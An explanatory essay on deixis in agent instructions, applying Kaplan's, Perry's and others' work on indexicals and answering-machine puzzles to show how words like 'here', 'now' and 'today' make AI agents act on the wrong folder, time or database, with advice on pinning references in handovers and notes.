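# Deixis in agent instructions: how "here", "now" and "this" lead AI agents to act on the wrong context

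## How "here", "now" and "this" get their meaning

Deixis is the use of words whose reference depends on the situation in which someone uses them. "I" refers to whoever is speaking, "today" refers to the current day, and "here", "now", "this" and "that" work similarly. The person, time, place or thing that such a word refers to on a given use is its referent. Linguists call these words deictic and philosophers call them indexical; Nunberg (1993), in *Indexicality and Deixis*, observes that the two labels often mean more or less the same. Deixis causes little trouble in most conversations because the speaker and listener are usually in the same place at the same time, but an AI agent often reads its instructions in a different place and at a different time from the person who wrote them.

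Suppose a developer is looking at a folder of leftover test output on her laptop and types "delete the old files here". The instruction is sensible because nobody will miss those files. She then pastes the line into a list of routine chores. A week later, an AI agent works through the list on the company's live server, in the folder that holds customers' uploads. The words have kept their dictionary meanings, but "here" now refers to the uploads folder, so the agent deletes the customers' files.

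An agent, in this sense, is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, usually over many steps, such as reading a file, running a command and using the output to choose the next command. The model has no clock or location of its own, so the software around it, called the harness, provides both. The harness also composes the prompt, offers the tools and sets the permissions. It therefore supplies context that a human listener would get from the scene. Message labels show whether the user, the developer or a tool is speaking. The date line in the prompt, or the system clock, gives the time. For place, the agent has the working directory in which the harness starts it, which is the folder from which a program interprets relative file names. It also has the machine it runs on and the accounts and databases its tools can reach.

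### A centre to point from

As Diessel explains in *Bühler's two-field theory of pointing and naming*, the psychologist Karl Bühler sorted words into two basic kinds in 1934. Naming words, such as "file" and "delete", get their meaning from their relations to other words. Pointing words, such as "here", "now" and "this", get theirs from the situation. They are interpreted relative to a centre that Bühler called the *origo*, the zero point of a coordinate system with axes for space, time and person. "Here" and "there" lie on the space axis, "now" and "then" on the time axis, and "I" and "you" on the person axis. In ordinary talk the centre is the speaker's position at the moment of speaking, though a storyteller can move it to an imaginary observer.

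Bühler thought pointing words steer the listener's search, and he compared the pure case to a signpost arrow with no place name on it. The developer's line is like such a signpost moved to another crossroads. The arrow still points down a road, but it may be the wrong one.

The linguist Charles Fillmore divided deixis into the usual three types, person, place and time, in lectures from 1971 that were published as *Lectures on Deixis* (Fillmore, 1997). He examined forms that a listener can interpret only by knowing who the participants are, where they are and when the sentence is spoken. His first example was "May we come in?" Interpreting "we" depends on knowing who the speaker and companions are. Interpreting "come", unlike "go", depends on knowing which side of the door the listener is on.

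Tense is also deictic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* describes some theorists' view that "Fred is hungry", said at a certain time, has roughly the content that Fred is hungry at that time. On that view, the content of a status line such as "the test database is empty" includes the time it was written, even though the line doesn't state a time.

Theorists disagree about how many words beyond the obvious list depend on context. Most would add "current". Some would add adjectives such as "old", which seem to need a standard of comparison (old for a log file, or old for a photograph?), and phrases with "every" or "all", which speakers nearly always restrict to some unspoken range. Others reply that these words have constant meanings and that speakers convey something narrower than what they literally say. In Nunberg's example, "The Times had every reporter cover a local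 athlete", "local" can mean local to the newspaper, to each reporter, or to the speaker. Whichever theory is right, an agent told to "restart the local server" has to decide what the server is local to.

Deixis differs from anaphora, in which a word refers back to something in the text. In "Johnny was riding a bike. He was having a good time", the reader finds the referent of "he" in the previous sentence. Bühler regarded this as pointing too, but within the stream of words. Anaphora can be ambiguous. In "Phil tickled Stanley. Liz poked him", "him" could be either man. But in "open the staging log and delete it", the referent of "it" is in the text, whereas an agent told to "delete the files here" has to look outside the text to find what "here" refers to.

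Ordinary ambiguity is different, because a word like "bank" has a few fixed meanings, which a dictionary can list. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, "you" has one conventional meaning and a virtually unlimited number of possible contents. The same is true of "here". A model with a perfect command of English could still misinterpret "here" because it lacks a fact about the situation.

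### One rule, two contexts

The account from which much current work starts is that of the philosopher David Kaplan. Kaplan (1977), in *Demonstratives*, calls a word indexical when its referent depends on the context of use and its meaning supplies a rule for finding that referent. He treats a context as a package of coordinates, which one can write as

c = ⟨a, t, p, w⟩

where *a* is the speaker, *t* the time, *p* the place and *w* the possible world, meaning a complete way things might be. (Kaplan's own word for *a* is "agent", which has nothing to do with AI agents.) He then separates two kinds of meaning. The *content* of a sentence is what someone says by using it in a particular context. Its *character* is the rule, fixed by linguistic convention, that determines the content in every context, and it is natural to think of this as what a competent speaker knows. Kaplan represents character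 as a function:

character: contexts → contents

For the simplest words the function just reads off a coordinate. Applied to *c*, "I" gives *a*, "now" gives *t* and "here" gives *p*.

We can apply the function to the developer's line, taking "old" to mean "last changed before today". The laptop context is c₁ and the server context is c₂, and their dates and folders are invented.

| Expression | Rule | In c₁ (laptop) | In c₂ (server) |
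|---|---|---|---|
| "now" | the time of the context | 4 March, 15:00 | 11 March, 02:00 |
| "today" | the day of the context | 4 March | 11 March |
| "here" | the place of the context | the scratch folder | the uploads folder |
| "the scratch folder on Dana's laptop" | the same in every context | the scratch folder | the scratch folder |

Kaplan's contents are things that can be true or false. An order is neither, but his theory still applies if we take the content of an order to be whatever would count as obeying it. In c₁, that means removing from the scratch folder every file last changed before 4 March. In c₂, it means removing from the uploads folder every file last changed before 11 March. The character is the same in both columns, and both calculations are correct.

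*Kaplan on Demonstratives*, a university course handout, states the standard assumption that the time and location of a context are when and where someone utters or writes the sentence. On that assumption, the note still refers to the scratch folder wherever anyone reads it, and the agent has applied the right rule to the wrong context. The assumption has exceptions, such as the recorded telephone message, but it shows why it helps to distinguish the writing context, in which someone composed the instruction, from the reading context, in which an agent carries it out.

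Kaplan also distinguishes the context in which someone speaks from the circumstances in which their statement is later judged true or false. If a speaker predicts that soon "all that is now beautiful" will have faded, the prediction concerns a future moment, but "now" still means the moment of speaking. An indexical keeps its original referent, and Kaplan argues that nothing in English except quotation can shift it to another context. By this rule, "in an hour, delete the files here" applies to the folder where the conversation began, even if the agent has since moved elsewhere. A shell, the program that runs typed commands, instead interprets a relative file name from the current working directory, so the same name can refer to one folder at the third step and another at the fortieth.

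Repeating the same words therefore doesn't reliably repeat the message. Kaplan quotes the German logician Gottlob Frege, who observed that someone who wants to say again what they said yesterday using "today" must replace it with "yesterday". A sentence with a constant character avoids this problem. Kaplan's example is "All persons alive in 1977 will have died by 2077", which expresses the same thing whenever anyone says it. He remarks that such sentences are very useful to people who want to leave historical records.

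### What "this" needs besides a rule

Kaplan calls "I", "now", "here" and "tomorrow" pure indexicals. Their linguistic rules are enough to determine what they refer to, so a person who says "I" while pointing at somebody else still refers to himself. "This" and "that" are demonstratives, which Kaplan considers incomplete without an accompanying demonstration, typically a pointing gesture. Even with a demonstration they can fail to refer, because the speaker may be pointing at a hallucination, at the wrong sort of thing (a flower that he takes for a man in disguise), or at too many things at once, as when he says "that vine" in front of two that have grown together.

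Philosophers have disagreed ever since about whether the gesture itself determines the reference, and Kaplan changed his own mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that in a later essay he held that the speaker's "directing intention" determines it and the gesture is only an outward sign of that intention. This fits the many cases in which nobody points at anything. But a speaker can have intentions that conflict without her knowing it. For example, she may intend to refer to Joe and also to the man she sees, when that man is not Joe. And if intention alone were sufficient, people could refer to anything they liked with any gesture, as Humpty Dumpty claimed to do with words. Other proposals also depend on facts outside the speaker's mind. Colin McGinn proposes that "that dog" refers to the first dog on the line from the speaker's finger. Jeffrey King requires both that the speaker intends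 the object and that an attentive hearer would take her to intend it. Some philosophers have concluded that no single mechanism covers every case.

These are competing designs for an agent. When a user types "fix this file" in a code editor, the open tab is the closest equivalent to pointing. Under McGinn's kind of rule, "this file" always refers to the file in the open tab. Under an intention rule, it refers to the file the user had in mind, which may be the one she was discussing a minute ago. Under King's double condition, it refers to nothing when the two differ. That may be the most useful result for software, because it identifies when the agent has reason to ask which file the user means.

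The line between the two classes is less clear than Kaplan's labels suggest. He concedes that "here" and "now" are vague about how large a region or how long a period they cover, and that "here" is a demonstrative when someone points at a city on a map and says "in two weeks ...". John Perry, another philosopher of language, classed both words as dependent on the speaker's intentions because of this vagueness. *Are 'here' and 'now' indexicals?* (2001) goes further and argues that they resemble demonstratives more than pure indexicals, so using "now" for a past time or "here" for a distant place is not deviant.

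The developer's line at least partly supports the critics. Her "here" might have meant the folder, the whole project or the laptop, and the place coordinate alone doesn't determine which. Fuchs (1992) notes that the prevailing conception of deixis relies on concrete physical and perceptual features of the speech situation. An agent has few of those, but it does have a working directory. Because that is always exactly one folder, the agent gets a precise location for "here" even when the speaker's meaning was loose.

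### Why the failure is silent

Kaplan and his critics were not discussing software in these works, so applying their account to agents is an inference. The rule gives "here" and "now" a referent in almost every context an agent can be in, because a running program can read a clock and nearly always has a working directory. An agent that applies the rule to the wrong context still gets a real folder or time, but not the one the writer meant.

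A wrong name usually stops the work, whereas a wrong context, such as the wrong working directory, usually lets it continue. Very few of the strings someone could type name a folder on a given machine, so a slip such as "uplaods" for "uploads" will usually match nothing and produce an error. There are exceptions. A misspelt name can happen to match another folder, some commands create whatever they fail to find, and some deletion commands have an option that suppresses the error. Conversely, a working directory can disappear while a program is using it, which can cause an error.

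In Kaplan's logic, "I am here now" is true whenever anyone says it, as anyone who understands the sentence knows, whereas "David Kaplan is in Portland on 26 March 1977" could be false. An agent that checks its location by asking whether it is "here" will pass on any machine. Asking whether it is on Dana's laptop is a better check, because the answer is no when the agent is on the server.

"This" does not always have a referent. If no file is open and nobody has mentioned one, the demonstrative in "this file" is incomplete, and the agent has a chance to notice. If a selection from an hour ago is still active in the editor, the agent can resolve "this file" as easily as "here".

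Such an error raises no warning because each individual step succeeds. On the server, the agent lists the folder, finds files from before today and deletes them, which it has permission to do. It then reports, "I deleted the old files here." That sentence is true in the agent's context, and the developer, who reads it at her laptop, has no reason to doubt it.

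## Deciding whose context an instruction refers to

The developer's chore list worked like a note left on a door, because she wrote it in one situation and the agent read it in another. Linguists distinguish a message's coding time, when someone writes or speaks it, from its receiving time, when someone reads or hears it. In conversation, the two coincide. *From the subject's point of view*, an essay on deixis, gives the example of a note on a colleague's office door that reads "back in 10 minutes". The ten minutes run from the coding time, so a visitor who doesn't know when the colleague wrote the note can't tell how long the wait will be. In eCampusOntario's *Deixis*, a textbook chapter, a student finds an undated note on a professor's door that reads "Working from home today. I'll be in the office tomorrow." The student understands the words but can't tell which day to come back.

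Readers interpret both of those notes relative to the coding time, but they interpret many notices relative to the receiving time. If a bar has a permanent sign promising free beer tomorrow, it never has to give any away, because each customer counts from the day they read the sign. "Tomorrow" has the same character on the bar's sign as on the professor's door, but a different anchor, which is the particular time, place, person or object from which a reader works out a deictic word. An agent that finds "tomorrow" in a task list also has to pick an anchor, which the word's dictionary meaning doesn't specify.

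### Why "I am not here now" is a puzzle

Philosophers have argued about this choice since the 1980s, mostly with answering machines as their example. The puzzle comes from Kaplan's logic, in which "I am here now" is true whenever anyone says it. Briciu (2017), in *Indexicals in Remote Utterances*, sets out the assumptions behind that result:

1. An indexical refers to whatever its character yields in the context of utterance.
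2. In that context, "I" yields the speaker, "here" the place and "now" the time.
3. The speaker is always at the place of the context at the time of the context.

Together these make "I am here now" true in every context, so its negation, "I am not here now", is false in every context. But suppose someone calls a friend's house and the answering machine plays "I am not here now". The caller takes this to mean that the friend is out at the time of the call, and will judge the message true if the friend is out.

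Sidelle (1991) named the problem in *The Answering Machine Paradox* and admitted that a note on a scrap of paper raises it just as well. Stevens (2020) calls messages "displaced communications" when their author may have left by the time an audience reads or hears them. Much of what people write for agents fits that description. Each solution to the puzzle either changes one of the three assumptions or denies that the caller is judging the literal meaning of the words.

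### Speaking at a distance

Sidelle gives up the assumption that the speaker is present. On his account, the owner of an answering machine records a greeting to arrange to assert something later. She asserts it only when the machine plays, and she does so in her own house although she is somewhere else. Similarly, someone who puts a bomb on a plane destroys the plane when the bomb explodes, even if the bomber is thousands of miles away by then. The place can change as well as the time. If a person writes "I'm not here now" at the office and leaves the note on the kitchen table, "here" means the house.

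Briciu strengthens the account by separating a token, a physical string of marks or sounds, from an utterance, an act of communication that uses a token. Suppose a stationmaster records "The train now approaching does not stop here" in a studio. Nobody would accuse her of lying because no train is approaching the studio. But if she later lets the station's system play the recording when she knows that no train is coming, she misinforms the passengers. So she only produced a token in the studio, and she makes her assertion when the recording is played. Likewise, someone who writes a scheduled prompt produces a token when she types it and gives an instruction each time the scheduler delivers it.

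Postcards seem to be a counterexample to this account. "It is beautiful here now", on a card from a resort, is about the resort on the day of writing, wherever the recipient reads it. Briciu replies that people use recordings either to get something they are saying now to an absent audience, as with the postcard, or to say something at a time when they will be away, as with the greeting. The reader has to work out which the writer was doing. Briciu thinks readers do this using contextual cues, familiarity with how people use such devices, and an ability to recognise other people's plans, none of which is specifically linguistic. This is a fair description of an agent's task, but it gives the agent little guidance on how to do it.

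The philosopher Roy Sorensen raises a different objection. If people can make assertions through recordings, then a video will containing the words "I am dead" lets a dead person assert something true. Sorensen considers this impossible, because anyone who asserts something implies that they believe it, and the dead have no beliefs. Briciu answers in *Indexicals and Communicative Affordances* that assertions made through recording devices succeed under different conditions from those made face to face.

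### The note that Jill reads late

The philosopher Stefano Predelli raised a harder case that also contains an instruction. In Briciu's retelling, John leaves home at 8 a.m. and writes a note for Jill, who usually returns at 5 p.m. The note says that he is "not here now" and asks her to meet him "in two hours" at a place called Cabo Real. Jill is late and reads it at 8 p.m. The meeting would be at 10 a.m. if the two hours started when John wrote the note, or at 10 p.m. if they started when Jill read it. Predelli thinks John wants to meet at 7 p.m., two hours after he expected Jill to read the note.

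This is a difficulty for Sidelle's account because nothing that could count as an utterance happened in the house at 5 p.m. Briciu accepts that no utterance took place, but argues that the feeling that "now" means 5 p.m. is about the utterance John would have made if Jill had come home on time.

Predelli proposes that readers should interpret indexicals relative to whatever context the writer intended, so that one principle covers greetings, postcards and late notes. Michaelson, in *Shifty Characters*, objects that it covers too much. Suppose a lecturer's office-mate is off sick and her students are waiting outside. The lecturer opens the door and shouts "I am not here now", intending the sentence to be interpreted as if the office-mate were speaking. The students will not understand this, yet on Predelli's view the lecturer has said something true, so the Humpty Dumpty problem also arises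 for "I".

Predelli can reply that what a sentence means is separate from what an audience takes it to mean. Michaelson answers that this removes the reason for changing Kaplan's theory, since the evidence against it was what callers take the greeting to mean. The exchange matters for agents because, like the students, they always have to infer the intention from the words and the scene alone.

### A convention for each medium

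Jonathan Cohen, another philosopher, proposes a smaller change. "I" still refers to the person who recorded the message, but "here" and "now" refer to the place and time at which someone plays or reads it. This agrees with Kaplan's account in face-to-face talk and easily explains the answering machine. It fails on the postcard, so Cohen suggests that "here" and "now" on a postcard are not true indexicals and get their referents from the picture and the postmark. In Michaelson's counterexample, a friend writes "It is beautiful here now" in sunshine but posts the card several weeks later, when the weather has turned. The postmark shows the later date, but "now" still refers to the sunny day.

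Voicemail is a problem for Cohen's rule about place. Connolly (2017), in *I'm here now; but I won't be here when you get this*, describes a landline whose unanswered calls go to the phone company's processing centre, which plays the owner's message, "I am not here now". "Now" is the time of playback, but "here" is the landline's address, even for a caller who knows about the processing centre. Similarly, an agent may run on a rented server in a data centre that the user has never heard of, and the user hardly ever means the data centre by "here".

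Michaelson instead proposes conventions that vary with the medium. In face-to-face talk and on postcards, "here" and "now" refer to where and when the words are produced, but on an answering machine they refer to where and when the message is played. Such conventions develop because speakers and audiences repeatedly need to settle on the same interpretation, and they explain why a caller can't choose to hear "now" as the time of recording.

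Some media have no single convention, which weakens this approach. Someone recording a will on video can say "Today I met with my lawyer", meaning the day of recording, or "Today you all received a phone call", meaning the day the family watches. Michaelson accepts both uses and says that no convention for video wills has emerged yet. Briciu takes the same sentences to show that the medium doesn't determine the anchor. Prompts for agents seem to resemble video wills. A project's instruction file, which a coding agent reads at the start of each session, could sensibly contain both "as of today we use the new build system" and "check today's error log first".

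Dingwall (1995), in *Hello. This Is Sally's answering machine*, studied about 150 messages from seven machines in German-speaking Switzerland, when the habits for using them were still forming. She argues that traditional accounts of deixis would predict more misunderstandings than actually occur. Practised callers may recognise a machine from the whirring before the greeting starts, and then know what sort of message to expect. An agent has a comparable cue only if the harness labels the text as a stored instruction rather than something a person has just typed.

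### Leaving the literal meaning alone

Åkerman's *Indexicals and Reference-Shifting* explores a way to keep even the simplest version of Kaplan's theory. On this view, "now" in the greeting literally refers to the time of recording, and callers work out the useful message using the same general skills they use to understand hints and figures of speech. Philosophers call this a pragmatic explanation.

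Michaelson had argued against such explanations with a standard test. A speaker can cancel a mere suggestion without contradiction, as in "they had a kid and got married, but not in that order". But if the owner of an answering machine records "I am not here right now" and adds that she is at home at the time of the call, the greeting sounds contradictory, which suggests that the time of the call is part of what "now" means there. Åkerman replies that cancelling the suggestion would leave only the absurd literal claim, so the greeting would sound bad even if the cancellation worked. A better test sentence is "I cannot take your call now", because the owner can add, oddly but without contradiction, that she is busy recording the message but will be able to answer when it plays.

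Michaelson objects more broadly that a caller who takes "now" to mean the time of recording has missed something basic, whereas pragmatic explanations suit subtler failures. Åkerman answers with the example of a sign in a lift: "If the elevator stops between two floors, press the emergency button." The second floor is between the first and the third, so a passenger who pressed the button on arriving there would be obeying the literal words, but would also have misunderstood the sign at a basic level. Ordinary readers go beyond the wording without noticing.

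Flera (2024), in *Deictic center split in delayed interpretation paradoxes*, also finds pragmatic solutions unsatisfactory because they make the greeting literally false every time it plays, and speakers are normally responsible for the truth of what they literally say. Connolly tries to soften this problem by treating the greeting as a game of make-believe, in which the caller imagines the owner speaking at the moment of the call.

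For an agent, it makes little difference whether the referent comes from a convention or from background knowledge, because all parties agree about what the caller understands. But the lift sign shows the danger of an agent applying only the literal rule.

### Letting the writer set the trigger

Radulescu (2025) points out in *On Detonating* that people are sure what "now" refers to in a note on a door, yet can't say when its writer performed the speech act. Non-linguistic actions raise the same problem. If one person shoots another, who dies later somewhere else, philosophers disagree about whether the killing happened at the time of the shot or over the whole interval between the shot and the death. If someone sets a kettle to boil in sixteen hours, it is hard to say when that person boiled the water. A theory that determines the referent of "now" from the time of the speech act therefore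 explains something clear by something obscure.

Radulescu instead proposes that a writer who uses "now" sets a condition, which he calls a detonation condition, and that the word refers to the time at which the condition is met:

"now" refers to *t* if and only if its condition is met at *t*

The condition that determines which time "now" refers to may be trivial. When a holidaymaker writes "the Sun is now finally out" on a postcard, "now" refers to the moment of writing, as it does when someone leaves a note saying they aren't cycling to work because it's raining now. On another postcard, "now" might refer to the moment when the recipient reads it. When a professor sticks "I'm not in right now" to the office door, the condition is that somebody reads the note, so "now" refers to a different time at each reading for as long as the note is up.

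Conditions can also determine whom "you" refers to. On a card with the words "you won't believe how good the wine is over here", "you" refers to the intended recipient, not to a neighbour who reads the card first. In the philosopher Andy Egan's example of a billboard with the words "Jesus loves you", "you" refers to whoever reads it.

To avoid the Humpty Dumpty problem, Radulescu holds that speakers choose from a short list of conditions that everyone who knows the language has learned. He sees no reason for a medium to have only one condition, which resolves the problem of the video wills. He believes that the writer's intention selects the condition but doesn't argue for this in the paper. He is also undecided about some notes that are read late. On his account, "now" in John's note to Jill refers to 8 p.m. if John meant "when you read this" and merely believed that she would read it at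 five. If John intended "now" to refer to five exactly, Radulescu has no clear intuition, because people have no established practice of using the word that way.

He adds that some new technology might establish one. A job scheduler is arguably such a technology, since it records when each run is due. If Friday's run starts on Saturday because the server was down, the people who rely on it will probably still want Friday's figures.

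### Three anchors for an agent

None of these philosophers was writing about AI agents, so the procedure here is an application of their work. It needs one more anchor than a door note does. Reading a note takes seconds, but an agent may work for hours, during which midnight can pass and the agent can move to another folder or account. The reading context therefore has to be divided, which leaves three candidates:

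- **The writing context** suits the postcard's "here", or "we keep the build scripts here" in a message about the folder on the author's screen.
- **The start of the run** is the situation in which the harness gives the agent the instruction. Like the professor's "right now", a word with this anchor gets a new referent every time, but it then keeps that referent for the whole run. "Summarise today's error log" is a typical case. For a scheduled run, the due time is usually a better guide than the time at which a delayed run happened to begin.
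- **The moment of each action** is the situation at the step where the agent uses the word. In "before each upload, check that nobody is editing the file now", a time fixed at the start would be out of date by the second upload.

The procedure is to go through the instruction one deictic word at a time:

1. Identify the coordinate on which the word depends, such as the day for "today" or the place for "here".
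2. Compare that coordinate in the three contexts. If it is the same in all of them, any anchor will do.
3. If it differs, ask what the writer could have had in mind. Something that was in front of her as she wrote points to the writing context. Something that she expected to be different on each occasion points to the start of the run, and something that changes while the agent works points to the moment of the action.

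The last step is a narrower version of the plan recognition that Briciu describes. It can still fail when the agent doesn't know what the writer could see.

### "Every Friday, send today's figures to everyone here"

Suppose a sales manager types this sentence into her team's chat channel at 15:00 on Friday 6 March, and the agent saves it as a scheduled job. At 23:50 the following Friday, once the day's last orders are in, the scheduler starts a run from the IT department's automation channel. The agent fetches the figures from the finance channel and is still there when it sends them at 00:10 on Saturday.

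| | Writing context | Start of the run | Moment of sending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Friday 6 March, 15:00 | Friday 13 March, 23:50 | Saturday 14 March, 00:10 |
| Place | sales channel | automation channel | finance channel |
| "today" | 6 March | 13 March | 14 March |
| "everyone here" | the sales team | the IT staff | the finance team |

The manager wants the sales team to receive the figures for 13 March, and no single column contains both. An agent that used only the writing context would send the sales team the figures for 6 March, and would send those same figures every week. An agent that used only the start of the run would send the figures for 13 March to the IT staff. An agent that used only the moment of sending would send the finance team ten minutes of Saturday's sales.

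"Today" should be read as the day the run starts, and "here" as the sales channel, where the manager wrote the instruction. The manager asked for the figures "every Friday", and there would be little point in sending the same day's figures each week. The manager was looking at the sales channel when writing "here", and may not have known that the automation channel existed.

This mixture is a problem for several theories. Under Kaplan's strict rule, "every Friday" can't shift the referent of "today", so "today" refers to 6 March. Briciu evaluates a whole sentence at one context of utterance, and Cohen ties both "here" and "now" to the receiving end. Michaelson reports the philosopher Brett Sherman's suggestion that a speaker who has chosen one way of conceiving the context must keep to it. Radulescu's proposal accommodates the sentence most easily because it attaches a condition to each use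 of a word, so different words in one instruction can have different anchors. Connolly's voicemail greeting also takes its time and place from different sources, and callers understand it easily.

A single phrase can take its meaning from more than one context. "Everyone here" depends on a time as well as a place, because people join and leave channels. If the agent took both from the writing context, a salesperson who joined on 10 March would not receive the figures, and anyone who had left the team since 6 March still would. The manager presumably means the channel she was writing in, with whatever members it has when the job runs.

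Suppose she tests the instruction before relying on it. At 15:05 on 6 March, still in the sales channel, she tells the agent to run the job once. A colleague has already posted the day's figures there, so the agent doesn't need to visit the finance channel. Each of the two expressions has three possible anchors, which gives nine ways to interpret the sentence (leaving aside changes of membership). On this run, all nine send the figures for 6 March to the sales team, but on 13 March they produce nine different results, only one of which she wanted.

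The reason is that a deictic word can change its referent between two contexts only if the coordinate on which it depends has changed. Writing *k* for that coordinate, *d* for the word, and *c* and *c′* for the two contexts:

if *k*(*c*) = *k*(*c′*), then the referent of *d* in *c* = the referent of *d* in *c′*

The test took place five minutes after the instruction was written, on the same day, so repeating it that afternoon would reveal nothing more about how the agent interprets "today". Repeating it at 15:00 the following Friday would catch an agent that takes "today" from the writing context. If the manager ran that test in the sales channel as well, with the figures again posted there, it would still not reveal which anchor the agent uses for "here".

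## Writing instructions, notes and handovers to be read elsewhere

The sales manager could have ruled out the eight unwanted interpretations with a longer sentence: "Every Friday at 23:50 London time, send the sales figures for that Friday to everyone who is a member of the channel #team-sales when the message goes out." An agent could start this job from any channel and finish it after midnight, and the sales team would still get Friday's figures.

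In her rewrite, she pins "here" by replacing it with a fixed identifier, the channel's name. She can't pin "today", because a weekly job needs a new date each week, so she states its anchor by writing "that Friday", which refers back to "every Friday" in the same sentence. The agent no longer has to look outside the text to find the day.

### Finding the words that depend on context

A writer can search a draft for "here", "now", "today", "this", "I" and "we". Other expressions are harder to spot because they don't look like pointing words. The most common is probably the present tense, as in "the tests pass", which describes the moment of writing. "The latest build" refers to a different build each time somebody publishes one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists other words that some theorists count as context-dependent. People usually call someone or something "ready" without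 saying what for. They use "can" and "may" for what is physically possible, what fits somebody's plans and what the rules allow.

The encyclopedia also describes a common test for context dependence. A sentence depends on context if two people could utter it at the same moment and say different things. For notes, the test should omit "at the same moment", because time is often what changes. The writer can imagine another agent pasting the sentence, unchanged, into a different project a month later. If the sentence could then be false or about something else, it needs rewriting.

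| In the draft | What it depends on | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| "the latest build" | which builds exist at the time | "build 4127", or "the newest build when the run starts" |
| "the current branch" | which version of the code is open in the agent's folder | "the branch fix-login" |
| "the local database" | the machine the agent runs on | "the database shop_test on the server db-stage-1" |
| "./logs" | the working directory | "/srv/shop/logs on db-stage-1" |
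| "all the tests" | the range the writer had in mind | "every test in /srv/shop/tests on db-stage-1" |
| "the server is ready" | the time, and what it is ready for | "at 16:40 UTC on 10 March 2026, the server was accepting test orders" |

A reference needs to specify every part of the context that could be different for the reader. For example, if two servers have the same layout, the full path /srv/shop/logs exists on both, so the writer also needs to name the server.

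### A handover between agents

Suppose an agent has spent an afternoon preparing an online shop's database for a migration, which is a script that changes how the database is organised. It has been working on staging, the copy that the company keeps for trying out changes. It leaves this for the agent that will finish the job:

> I've copied the customer table here and the tests pass. The current backup is fine, so you can delete the old one tomorrow. Then run the latest migration on the local database.

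A version for a reader in another place, on another day, might be:

> The agent assigned to ticket 512 wrote this note on Tuesday 10 March 2026 at 16:40 UTC, while connected to the database shop_staging on the server db-stage-1.
>
> At that time, shop_staging contained a full copy of the customer table, and all 212 tests in /srv/shop/tests on db-stage-1 passed.
>
> On Wednesday 11 March 2026, after 09:00 UTC, delete /backups/shop-03-03.dump from db-stage-1. Keep /backups/shop-03-10.dump.
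>
> Then run migration 0047 on shop_staging. Don't run it on any other database.

The first line records the context in which the text was written, so the reader can work out what any deictic word the writer forgot to replace refers to. The professor's undated note gave its readers no way to do this. Putting "the tests pass" in the past tense makes it a report that stays true even if somebody breaks the tests overnight.

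For other changes, the writer has to decide what it meant. "You can delete the old one" might be a request, a permission or a remark that nothing depends on the file. "The old one" is also clear only if there are exactly two backups. If a nightly job makes a third before Wednesday, "the current backup" will refer to a file that nobody has checked, and "the old one" could be either of the others. "The local database" is the most dangerous phrase in the draft, because a second agent that starts work on the live server would take it to mean the live database.

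The first agent can best make these changes, since it has the connection open and the list of backups in its context, while the second would have to guess. Exact names can also prevent a wrong deletion if the second agent connects to the wrong server. /backups/shop-03-03.dump probably doesn't exist there, so the deletion would fail with an error, whereas an instruction to delete the "old one" could succeed because almost any server with backups has an old one.

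### A note for a later session

When an agent starts a new session, it often has nothing from the previous one except what the harness passes on and its own notes, so those notes are handovers to itself. The AI researchers Agre and Chapman (1988) make a similar point in *What are plans for?*, where they say that using your own plan is much like using one that somebody else has given you.

People normally update their beliefs as time passes. Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, describes someone who thinks first that a meeting will begin, then that it is beginning and finally that it has begun, while believing the same thing about noon throughout. Rip Van Winkle, who slept for twenty years, missed these adjustments and woke up with mostly false beliefs, such as that he was a young man. A saved note is in the same condition every time an agent opens it. Suppose the agent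 saves this one:

> The test database is empty, so it's safe to reset. I'm halfway through renaming the settings files. Priya is away this week, so don't touch this file until she's back.

It could save this instead:

> On 10 March 2026 at 17:05 UTC, every table in shop_test on db-stage-1 had zero rows. Count the rows again before resetting shop_test. At 17:10 UTC that day, the settings files from A to M in /srv/shop/config on db-stage-1 had their new names, and those from N to Z still had their old ones. Ask Priya before editing payments.yaml in that folder. She returns on Monday 16 March 2026.

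The first entry separates what the agent observed from what it concluded. "It's safe to reset" was true only because the tables were empty, and someone may have added data since. A date shows how old the observation is but not whether it still holds, so the entry also includes an instruction to repeat the count.

### What a fixed description leaves out

The philosopher W. V. Quine called a sentence *eternal* if its truth value stays the same no matter who says it or when. Much of mathematics consists of eternal sentences, and a report of a single event is also eternal if the writer supplies the time, place and people. We can also call an order eternal if the same action would count as obeying it wherever and whenever an agent reads it. "Run migration 0047 on shop_staging" comes close, as long as the names keep referring to the same things.

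Quine also had a test for choosing the replacement, which is useful for checking a rewrite. The replacement should be a sentence that the speaker could have used in the original situation without harming, as far as he could foresee, what he was trying to do. Changing the sales manager's "today" to "6 March" would fail this test, even though it would make her sentence more nearly eternal.

Even a careful writer cannot replace every context-dependent expression and leave the agent with nothing to work out. Perry's argument shows why. He once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped only when he came to believe something he would express as "I am making a mess".

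If we replace "I" with a name, the explanation no longer works. "John Perry is making a mess" doesn't explain why he stopped unless we add that he believed he was John Perry, and that belief needs the indexical too. A description such as "the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi" needs the same addition. If he has shaved and forgotten about it, the description is also false of him, even though he is still making a mess. Perry calls the indexical *essential* for this reason.

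Another of Perry's examples is closer to an agent's position. A man who wrote a hiking guide is lost beside a lake. He knows that the way out from Gilmore Lake is along the Mt. Tallac trail, but he doesn't move until he comes to believe "this is the Mt. Tallac trail and that is Gilmore Lake". Perry also imagines two lost campers who trust the same guidebook. They could mark all the same eternal sentences as true and still disagree about where they are.

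Suppose that two agents receive the rewritten handover, one connected to shop_staging and the other to the live database. Even if both accept every sentence in it, each still has to establish that *this* connection goes to shop_staging before it can safely run the migration. A longer description doesn't remove that step. If the writer adds the server's network address, for example, the agent has to find out whether its own connection goes to that address.

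Critics including Ruth Millikan, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever have disputed the claim that indexicals are essential. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, replies that he never posited an inner word for "I" or "now", though many readers thought he did. A man who sees a waiter put a full mug in front of him can learn that he has a beer without a special word in his head, because seeing gives him information about what is near him.

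Some commands let an agent check which context it is in. If it queries the open connection for the name of its database, the result describes that connection, whichever one it is, and the agent can compare it with the pinned name. Finding "shop_staging" in a settings file is weaker evidence, because the file may describe a connection other than the one the agent is using.

### When to leave the deictic word in

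Perry calls a sentence *efficient* if people can use it in different situations to say different things. "Before you finish, run the formatter on every file you have changed" is efficient because it works for every agent on every task. The writer couldn't replace it with a list of files, because the agent hasn't changed any when the instruction is written.

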